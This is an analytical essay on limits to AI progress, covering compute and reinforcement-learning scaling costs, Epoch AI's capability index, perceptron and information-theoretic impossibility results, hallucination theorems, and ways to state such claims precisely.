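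The 5 per cent error target was also lower than the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 at about 6 per cent. A classifier that identified every image correctly would be marked wrong on those images, and a classifier could reach 5 per cent only by reproducing some of the mistakes. This limit comes from the benchmark, so a larger budget would not remove it.

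Thompson and colleagues correctly predicted that costs would rise steeply across the field. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Companies paid because the systems had become worth far more than a better ImageNet score. Thompson and colleagues were also right that the field would need more efficient methods or much more money, and developers obtained both.

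### Reinforcement learning and inference

Ord's argument for a slowdown concerns the methods that have driven recent progress. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting models can use long chains of thought well, so developers can get better answers by using more inference compute.

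*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the returns to inference compute and RL compute using two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times the RL compute. The RL slope is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL takes $100^2 = 10{,}000$ times the compute. Ord then uses earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model as much as a 100-fold increase in training, roughly one GPT generation. Getting the same improvement through RL would take $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times the compute.

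Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started so small. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI suggested was the case for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by almost 10. Another million-fold increase in RL would then need about a million times the total training compute. Ord calculates that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres, then using five years of the world's electricity.

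By the formula above, a millionfold increase takes 5.1 years at a growth rate of 15 times a year and 9.2 years at 4.5 times a year. The 5.1-year figure assumes that physical compute keeps growing 5 times a year, which the industry probably can't keep up for that long. So if Ord's estimate is right, RL alone can't sustain the pace of the GPT generations.

Inference has a different drawback, because a company pays for it every time somebody uses the model but pays for training only once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord imagines a system that would cost a dollar an hour to run if its ability came from better pretraining, but 10,000 dollars an hour if the same ability came from 10,000 times as much inference. Few people would use it at that price. He also mentions a preview of OpenAI's o3 that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could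 do in minutes.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord checked whether this is already happening, using a METR chart that shows how long a task each agent can complete at different levels of spending. He divided the cost of each task by the time a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and $120 is also the hourly rate he gives for a human software engineer. The cost of one attempt therefore rose from about $10 to $240, although the task was less than three times as long, and half the attempts at two-hour tasks fail. Models that managed longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, but Ord calls the correlation weak and suspects that METR's estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

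In a forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord's overall forecast is that the boost AI has received from added compute since 2020 will halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will continue to hold, because extra compute could stop being worth its price even if they do. He also allows that a new way to use compute may take over from the old ones, as several successive technologies did in computer chips.

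### Cheaper answers and larger revenues

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that longer chains of thought explain much of the gain from RL. It mainly objects that he compares models that were all the best available at release, and so misses how quickly the cost of a given ability falls. To score about 27 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 generated 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

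Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of AI ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But very small models may never become good agents, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the trend may overstate the savings on real work. Falling prices also address only part of Ord's concern, because they affect how soon users can afford a new ability, while his forecast is about how fast new abilities appear.

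The estimate for RL is weaker. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. Epoch AI cites research in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another, although at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope halves the exponent, so the factor of a million becomes 1,000. With growth of 15 times a year, that increase takes 2.6 years instead of 5.1. Because training methods can differ this much, the graphs for one early model don't establish how RL scales in general.

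Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects that agents use more compute partly because they now do larger jobs, just as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. Ord's hourly figures already divide by the length of the task, so larger jobs don't fully explain them. But because the jobs are growing, a rising cost per task is not evidence that an agent is becoming uneconomic.

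A company cares whether the work is worth more than it costs. In the discussion thread, Ben West cites OpenAI's claim that its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, so the growing spending pays for itself. Ord doubts that compute caused the revenue growth. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence for revenue to rise exactly in proportion to compute when loss falls only as the 0.05th power of compute. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

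The direction of causation matters little for supply as long as revenue keeps up with compute spending, as it has so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to more than 47 billion by May 2026. The company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Revenue can't grow this fast for long, and when its growth slows, so will the borrowing that depends on it.

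AI systems could also speed up efficiency gains by doing AI research themselves. If they doubled the yearly gain from 3-fold to 6-fold, a 70-fold step would take 1.9 years even if physical compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, which would make up for most of the delay from slower hardware. But research needs compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow this progress too.

Outside evidence on this is limited. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 and summarised by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. The assessment is a subjective judgement about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

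### Has progress slowed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

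Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In another analysis, it found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, and only 6 for models that don't reason. The 14-point rate was unchanged when Epoch AI updated its trends page on 5 November 2026, so the index shows no slowdown up to autumn 2026. This is consistent with Ord's expectation of at most a modest slowdown in 2026.

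We can use the index to estimate the size of a slowdown. If 14 points a year come from a 15-fold yearly increase in effective compute, a tenfold increase adds about 12 points. If physical compute grows 1.5 times a year and efficiency gains stay the same, effective compute grows 4.5 times a year and the index rises by about 8 points. However, the number of points per tenfold increase isn't stable. In 2024 the index began rising nearly twice as fast, with no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The change coincided with reasoning models, so if gains from RL and longer reasoning ran out and nothing replaced them, progress might return to its earlier rate of 6 to 8 points a year. Both calculations give roughly half the current pace, which is close to Ord's forecast. Chip supply suggests the slowdown would come in about 2029, while Ord's date of 2027 depends on his estimates for RL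 and inference.

A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index, on tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of employees. Ord makes a related point about RL, which works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Benchmarks mostly test such tasks, so they may hide slower progress on everything else.

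It is therefore reasonable to expect AI progress to slow substantially around the end of the decade if investment levels off, efficiency gains stay near 3 times a year and no new method takes over from RL. Rising compute requirements do not justify a claim that progress will halt, because even with a fixed stock of chips, algorithmic improvement at current rates would deliver the next 70-fold step in about four years. These dates depend most on the rate of efficiency gains, which is also the least certain input, with published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Chip supply is easier to observe. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5 times a year in November 2026, and a sustained fall in that growth rate would be an early sign that the slower rows of the table apply.

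## Which limits remain when the model class changes?

Every estimate of the compute needed for further progress assumes some class of models. Developers have changed classes several times, and some limits disappeared when they did. Other limits follow from the information in the input or from what any program can compute, so they apply to every class of model and to people as well.

### Parity and connectedness

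In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed a type of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. It has a grid of input points, each on or off. A layer of fixed units receives input from the points, and an output unit adds up the weighted signals from the fixed units and compares the sum with a threshold. Training changes only the weights on these signals.

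The order of such a network is the largest number of input points connected to any one unit. Minsky and Papert wanted the order to stay small because they thought these machines were interesting for how they combined many pieces of local information. Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark 1, had 400 input points and connected each unit to at most 40 of them, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991).

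Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd) only if at least one unit looks at every point. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so if some set of weights works, its average over all rearrangements of the points works too. With the averaged weights, the sum for a network of order $k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of active points, $m$. The sum has to be above the threshold when $m$ is odd and below it when $m$ is even, so it crosses the threshold $n$ times as $m$ goes from 0 to $n$. A polynomial of degree $k$ can do that at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$. With 400 points, at least one unit would have to look at all 400, ten times as many as the Mark 1 allowed.

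Connectedness (whether the active points form a single figure) is also difficult. Suppose each unit sees only a small area. Minsky and Papert drew a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected if we change its left end or its right end, but not if we change both. No unit sees both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. Writing $S_{00}$ for the weighted sum of the original figure, $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ for the sums after one change, and $S_{11}$ for the sum after both, we get

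$$S_{11} = S_{10} + S_{01} - S_{00}.$$

The sums $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ must be above the threshold, and $S_{00}$ must not be. Then $S_{11}$ is above the threshold too, so the network wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. If the units can take input from points anywhere on the grid, the required order still grows with the grid's size, and is many hundreds for a grid of 100 by 100 points.

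These theorems cover only networks with one layer of units that each take input from a few points. If units can take input from the whole grid, 401 threshold units can compute the parity of 400 points. The 400 units in the first layer test whether at least one point is active, at least two, and so on up to 400. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts these signals, starting with addition, which gives 1 for an odd number of active points and 0 for an even number. A deeper network can compute parity with units that each have only a few inputs, by combining the points' values in pairs with 399 small exclusive-or circuits over nine rounds.

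Researchers in the 1960s knew that more layers would help, but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, and called testing this an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people, like perceptrons, can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network of several layers contributed to an error.

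Olazaran found that the first wave of neural-network research was already in decline when *Perceptrons* appeared, although many accounts blame the book for ending it. One account from 1988, which Olazaran quotes, describes an almost total shift of funding to the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols. But the book's main arguments were well known by the mid-1960s, and two of the leading groups had moved to other work before it was published. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which had funded Rosenblatt, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

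Olazaran nonetheless regards Minsky and Papert's book as the last push, and influencing funding was one of their motives. Papert (1988) calls the standard history a romantic story with fairy-tale resonances, though he admits he is not a neutral observer.

### Recurrent networks and grid puzzles

Before transformers, the standard networks for language were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws compared LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from further context after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving. Someone who had studied only LSTMs could have mistaken this plateau for a property of language.

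*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the two designs also have different scaling exponents. This makes the advantage of transformers grow with compute. Suppose an LSTM and a transformer perform equally well at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and their reducible losses then fall with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12. To match a transformer trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, the LSTM needs

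$$10^{15} \times \left(10^{8}\right)^{0.12/0.10} = 10^{24.6}$$

FLOP, or 40 times as much. (The exponents here are only illustrative.)

Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments and could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They found that many other innovations made little difference to the exponents, which fits Liu and Gore's view that most architectural changes affect only the coefficients.

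Another apparent limit disappeared much faster. Each puzzle in the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to about 95 per cent by September 2026. Over that period, developers came to rely on models with long chains of thought and on programs that generate, test and revise many candidate solutions.

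The change of class doesn't explain the whole increase. Developers also used more training compute, more reinforcement learning and more money per puzzle. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that adding a program to refine answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle nearly 40-fold. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better search from that of more inference compute. ARC Prize also found signs that Gemini 3 was trained on data from the organisation's benchmarks. Changing the class wasn't enough for multilayer networks either, which also needed backpropagation and faster computers.

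These cases show that a limit on one model class may not apply to the next, but they don't guarantee that researchers will find a suitable class in time. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the popularisation of backpropagation. People also remember the obstacles that researchers overcame better than the designs that failed. In each of these cases, people or ordinary programs could already do the task. A short program can test connectedness by marking one active point, then its active neighbours, then theirs, and checking whether any active points are left unmarked. This showed that the limit didn't apply to every method, but researchers still had to work out how to build a network that would learn the task.

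### What the input leaves open

If the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, a better architecture can't supply it. Majumdar expresses this limit in terms of entropy. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the correct output. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before we see the input, measured in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, $I(X;Y)$, is the information that the input gives about the output. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

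$$R^{*} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

Suppose a visitor asks an AI assistant which of eight equally likely rooms a meeting is in. Identifying the room takes three bits. If each floor has two rooms and the message mentions the floor, it provides two of those bits, so the ceiling is 2/3.

To prove that no model can exceed the ceiling, let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's output. The model sees only $X$, so $\hat{Y}$ gives no information about $Y$ beyond what $X$ already gives, and $I(\hat{Y};Y \mid X) = 0$. We can write the information that $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ together give about $Y$ in two ways:

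$$I(X;Y) + I(\hat{Y};Y \mid X) = I(\hat{Y};Y) + I(X;Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore $I(\hat{Y};Y) \leq I(X;Y)$, and dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so more compute can't raise it.

More context helps. If the assistant can also see the meeting calendar, it has all three bits and the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar proves that extra context $\tilde{C}$ raises the ceiling by $I(\tilde{C};Y \mid X)/H(Y)$. Further information could close part of the remaining gap. The rest is due to subjective judgement, as in creative writing, where no amount of information determines which output is correct.

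Despite its name, the ceiling does not limit accuracy, and the best achievable accuracy can be below or above it. Without the calendar, the ceiling is two thirds, but the best possible assistant names the right room only half the time. If 99 per cent of meetings are in the same room and the message gives no clue, the ceiling is zero, but an assistant that always names that room is right 99 per cent of the time. Majumdar also derives a lower bound on the failure rate itself, but in the eight-room example that bound is zero even though half the answers are wrong.

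Majumdar argues that ceilings differ between tasks by comparing benchmarks on which the top five models have similar scores. In mathematics those scores are close to perfect, while in writing most are well below the maximum. But similar scores at one date can also come from a weakness that the models share. In May 2025, for example, every AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was between 0 and 3 per cent, though 3 per cent was not a ceiling.

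### Inevitable hallucination

Other theorems concern questions with definite answers. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. They prove that for every list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable way to assign correct answers to questions that makes every model in the list hallucinate on infinitely many of them. The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique behind the time-hierarchy theorem.

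Suppose every answer is a whole number. We number the models and the questions, and define the correct answer to question $i$ as one more than the largest answer that the first $i$ models give to that question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from the second question on, and model 3 is wrong from the third on. This pattern continues however long the list is.

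The theorem doesn't imply that a model will ever get the capital of France wrong, because the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. A new program can answer every question correctly by running the listed models and adding one to the largest answer. So for every list, there are questions its models get wrong, but this doesn't imply that any question is beyond every model. Majumdar notes that proofs like this show that failures must occur, but not how many to expect on a given task.

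*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) allows models to abstain. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates by the paper's definition. Such a program has limited use, but it shows that false statements are avoidable even when some questions are unanswerable.

They explain hallucination partly by the training data. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They also blame benchmarks that give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", because a guess then costs nothing. They suggest deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected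 score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and it pays to answer only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

### Limits that people share

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than 40 impossibility results relevant to AI, although they mark several as unproved, such as Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). The list also includes Rice's theorem, which has been proved and implies that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever show a particular behaviour.

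Encryption can also make an answer impossible to recover. With a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount that only the recipient knows. The text QXJVD could then stand for any five-letter word, so without the key it reveals nothing except the length of the message. Most encryption uses shorter keys and relies on attackers having limited computation. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys of a common type of cipher at $10^{18}$ keys a second would take about ten trillion years, but nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

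Chaos also limits prediction. If errors in a temperature forecast double every day, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree in ten days. Measuring the starting temperature a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, and extra compute can't replace the missing measurements.

People face the same limits. The entropy bound applies to anyone who sees only $X$, so a doctor reading a patient's notes can't get more information than the notes contain. If a person's answers follow some computable rule, we can add that person to the list in the hallucination proof. People can't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key or predict next year's weather day by day.

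A limit that applies to every system can't be lower than what a person has already achieved with the same input. People are already at the limit for some tasks, such as predicting fair coin tosses, but none of these theorems implies that human performance is the best possible in medicine, engineering or research. The limit also depends on the input. A doctor who examines the patient has more information than a model that reads only the notes, so the model's limit is lower until somebody gives it images or further test results.

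### Can anyone model intelligence?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for a limit that applies to machines but not to people. They restate the case from their earlier book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. If they are right, faster hardware would make no difference.

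Their formal argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many runs. They give a non-ergodic example from the economics literature, a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss leave a player with $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ times the original amount. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while the typical player has lost more than 99 per cent of their wealth.

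Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning, where the usual guarantees assume that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing new distributions, so no training set is adequate.

But the gamble itself is easy to model. A program can calculate the probability of every outcome and find that someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But the gamble is non-ergodic, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, and the argument needs a further reason. They are right that low error in training doesn't guarantee low error under new conditions, but the error may still be low.

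Universal approximation theorems don't rule out limits to AI capability, though people often argue that they do. The theorems prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They don't show that training will find the right weights, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function of this kind.

Another objection to their view is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it in principle. They reply that nobody can obtain the necessary model, because it would have to specify the initial state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles. They accept that the brain is physical, and don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them.

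Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that they assert in the first edition of their book that there can't be a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but support only the claim that nobody currently knows one. A proof of logical impossibility would derive a contradiction, as Alan Turing did when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. The new paper adds the argument from ergodicity, but that doesn't derive a contradiction either.

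Rapaport also questions whether a complete model is necessary. Developers need a system whose abilities fall within the human range, which doesn't require copying a particular brain down to its particles. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so a self-driving car, for example, can be safer than a human driver without being perfectly safe.

This objection applies to the new paper too, because Landgrebe and Smith claim that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, at least one physical system copes with such processes without a complete model of them. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show why no machine could do the same.

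Landgrebe and Smith's strongest evidence concerns benchmarks. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Seeing the solutions raises scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that unreliable benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that models continue to improve on tests designed to keep them from seeing solutions in advance.

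Landgrebe and Smith also predict that, on new tasks developers can't train for, machines will fail to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. OpenAI's solutions to open mathematical problems count against the prediction as worded, since nobody had written those proofs before. But mathematics has fixed rules, and their main claim is about open-ended environments. In Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, none of six models did the work of Epoch's staff to the expected standard, which fits that claim better. Those tests covered only six current models, though, so they don't establish Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever do such work.

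## How can a claim about limits be stated precisely?

The sentence "AI agents can't complete long software tasks" could be about every agent that anyone will ever build, or about how a few agents did in a test last year. A precise version lets the reader see which claim the writer means and recognise evidence against it.

### Nine questions

The evidence for the sentence comes from METR's tests, as summarised by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In 2025, the best agents completed tasks of two and a half hours about half the time, and fewer than a quarter of four-hour tasks. Nine questions help to work out what this supports:

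1. Which models does the claim cover, and how do people run them? These were agents that work through a task in many steps, so the results don't describe models that answer in one pass.
2. What resource is in question, and what is the scaling variable? Here the scaling variable is the length of the task, in the time a skilled person needs. The figures don't show how much more compute would help.
3. What is the task, and what counts as success? METR used 170 tasks from research and software engineering. At 80 per cent success, the agents managed only 20 to 30 minutes.
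4. Is it about the worst case or the typical case? These are averages, so a particular four-hour task may be easy.
5. What does it assume without proof? It needs no mathematical conjecture, but anyone who applies it to ordinary jobs assumes that the test tasks resemble them.
6. Over what range did researchers collect the data? The tasks took people between a few minutes and a few days, and the models date from 2019 to 2025. A claim about 2030 extends the curve.
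7. How much compute is available, and at what date? To claim that long tasks will stay out of reach, we would have to compare the compute they need with the compute developers will have.
8. What ways round the limit do people already know? Developers can train better models, check each step or divide the task.
9. What observation would refute it? An agent that completes most four-hour tasks would refute the claim that agents can't do them.

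The answers lead to a narrower sentence:

> In METR's tests in 2025, the best AI agents completed fewer than a quarter of the software tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 refutes the original sentence if "long" means four hours, but the narrower sentence is still true.

### Choosing the verb

Much of the exaggeration in claims about limits comes from the word "cannot", which people use for several kinds of evidence.

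| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot | A proof for the whole class, whatever the budget | If a message names only the floor, no assistant can pick the right one of two equally likely rooms more than half the time |
| Cannot unless a conjecture fails | A proof that depends on a named conjecture | One-pass transformers of fixed depth cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations unless TC0 equals NC1 |
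| Cannot within this budget | A minimum cost in actual units, and the size of the budget | At ten tokens per move, a model cannot write out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks in 64,000 tokens |
| Has not yet | Dated tests of named models | By May 2026, no model on METR's chart had completed eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time |
| Costs more each step | A proved or fitted relation, with its range | In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute |
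| Will slow by this date | A cost relation, forecasts of supply and efficiency, and a probability | Progress will probably slow by 2030 if investment in chips levels off |

A theorem that gives only a growth rate doesn't support a "cannot within this budget" claim, because it leaves out the constant factor. A "has not yet" claim needs the least evidence but goes out of date the fastest.

### Five claims rewritten

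Yuan and colleagues write that transformers are "provably unable to represent many essential symbolic functions under realistic settings". The theorems they survey support a narrower claim:

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision that answers in one pass cannot compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs. With logarithmic precision, it cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations of five objects unless TC0 equals NC1.

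The new version has a more specific subject because the "realistic settings" exclude chain of thought, which isn't realistic for models that reason before they answer. It names two tasks instead of "many essential symbolic functions" because fixed-depth circuits can do multi-digit addition, one of the survey's own examples. "Arbitrarily long" is necessary because 80 layers are enough for 262,144 permutations. "Provably" holds for parity without any conjecture, but for permutations at logarithmic precision it depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Yuan and colleagues state only that TC0 is contained in NC1. No benchmark score could refute the new version. That would take an error in a proof, although a proof that the two classes are equal would make the second sentence empty.

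The claim about agents comes from Sikka and Sikka, who write that "beyond a certain complexity, LLMs are incapable of carrying out computational and agentic tasks". They mean any complexity above $N^2 \cdot d$, their estimate of the cost of one pass through the model, although a response usually takes many passes. Futurism described this level as "pretty low", and quoted Vishal Sikka as saying of agents that "there is no way they can be reliable". But part of the paper's discussion suggests a version that is correct. It imagines a prompt that asks for more floating-point operations than the model performs in its response. If we count the whole response, this gives:

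> A language model that uses $B$ operations to produce a response cannot itself carry out a calculation that needs more than $B$ operations.

The revised claim replaces "a certain complexity" with the budget $B$, so it now belongs under "cannot within this budget". The word "itself" excludes calculations that the model hands to other software. The revised claim omits "agentic tasks" because agents use such software and nobody has shown that booking a hotel exceeds the budget.

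The new claim is true but weak. The small Llama model that Sikka and Sikka measured uses 6.4 billion FLOP per token, or 64 trillion operations to write 10,000 tokens. Multiplying two 40,000-by-40,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes the same number of multiplications. The model would make mistakes on far smaller matrices, so we learn almost nothing about its reliability from the bound. To judge its reliability, we need its failure rate on the work people give it.

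For learning, Yuan and colleagues write that neural networks' ability to learn is "fundamentally limited by principles established in classical learning theory". They cite Valiant's work from 1984 and connect the limit to rules whose output jumps suddenly. A version that the theory supports is:

> If secure cryptography is possible, no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples.

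This states the unproved assumption and makes clear that the limit is on learning every rule, so a fast method may still learn the rules that matter to its users. It leaves out sudden jumps, because a rule can have a jump and be easy to learn. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, and a learner has put the cut-off at 0.501. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner is wrong on 0.1 per cent of them. Its worst-case error is still 1, the maximum, because it is completely wrong about 0.5005. More examples reduce the average error towards zero, but the worst-case error stays at 1 unless the learner finds the exact cut-off.

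The titles of two papers on hallucination show the same difference. *Hallucination is Inevitable* proves that every model on a list fails on some questions, but acknowledges that the proof offers little insight into probabilities. The other paper is *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). Both titles can be true, because infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of the questions people ask.

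The sentence about exponents is already fairly precise. In the discussion thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord writes that "you need to double compute 20 times to get log-loss to halve". With its conditions added, it becomes:

In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to transformers in 2020, halving the total loss takes about a million times as much training compute. Under that law, loss approaches zero as compute grows, so the law must fail at some scale.

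Naming the fit matters because other fits have different exponents, and "total" matters because some of the loss may be irreducible. The restated claim also omits "need", since better algorithms can replace some of the physical compute. If efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow a million-fold in 12.6 years without any new hardware. Ord's sentence therefore supports "costs more each step". In the same thread he rightly concludes that gains from scaling are "naturally time-limited", because their inputs can't grow exponentially forever, but this doesn't establish when the gains will end.

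On the optimistic side, the post *10 quick takes about AGI* starts from the observation that scaling laws are facts about particular architectures and training methods. It then predicts that progress "will not be limited much by the availability of compute". The observation supports only this:

> A better architecture or training method could need less compute for the same result, but nobody knows how long such improvements will continue.

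The revised claim says "could" instead of "will" because a law that applies to one design doesn't imply that researchers will find a better one. When a commenter objected that more compute still seems highly relevant, the post's author replied that it would help, but that researchers "will always be able to make meaningful and practical advances" by improving algorithms. Past progress can't establish "always", and most of the algorithmic progress of recent years took place while compute was growing quickly, so it doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without that growth. The author could make the original prediction testable by naming a level of compute. For example, the prediction could be that a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, including the compute for any larger model it learned from, will hold the top score on a capability index at the end of 2028. If no such model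 came close, that would count against the prediction.

### From a vague forecast to a testable one

Ord's forecast of "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" is hard to check because it doesn't define "appreciable", name a measure of progress or give a final date. His related forecast, that the boost from compute will halve, also caused confusion. Ben West asked whether the boost would halve again with each generation of models. Ord answered that the slowdown wasn't a constant factor and was hard to describe in detail.

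A forecast that somebody can check needs a probability, a deadline and a resolution rule, which is a procedure for deciding whether it came true. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it would rise by 28 over two years at that rate. One way to make Ord's forecast testable is:

> There is a 60 per cent chance that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by less than 20 points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2028. Epoch AI's table of 31 January 2029 determines the outcome. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, its conversion between the old and new scales applies. If it has stopped publishing the index, the forecast is void.

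The 60 per cent and the 20 points are illustrations, not Ord's figures. He might object to the measure, because he expects benchmarks, especially those that ignore rising costs, to miss part of the slowdown. A second forecast could therefore exclude any model that costs more than a person doing the same work.

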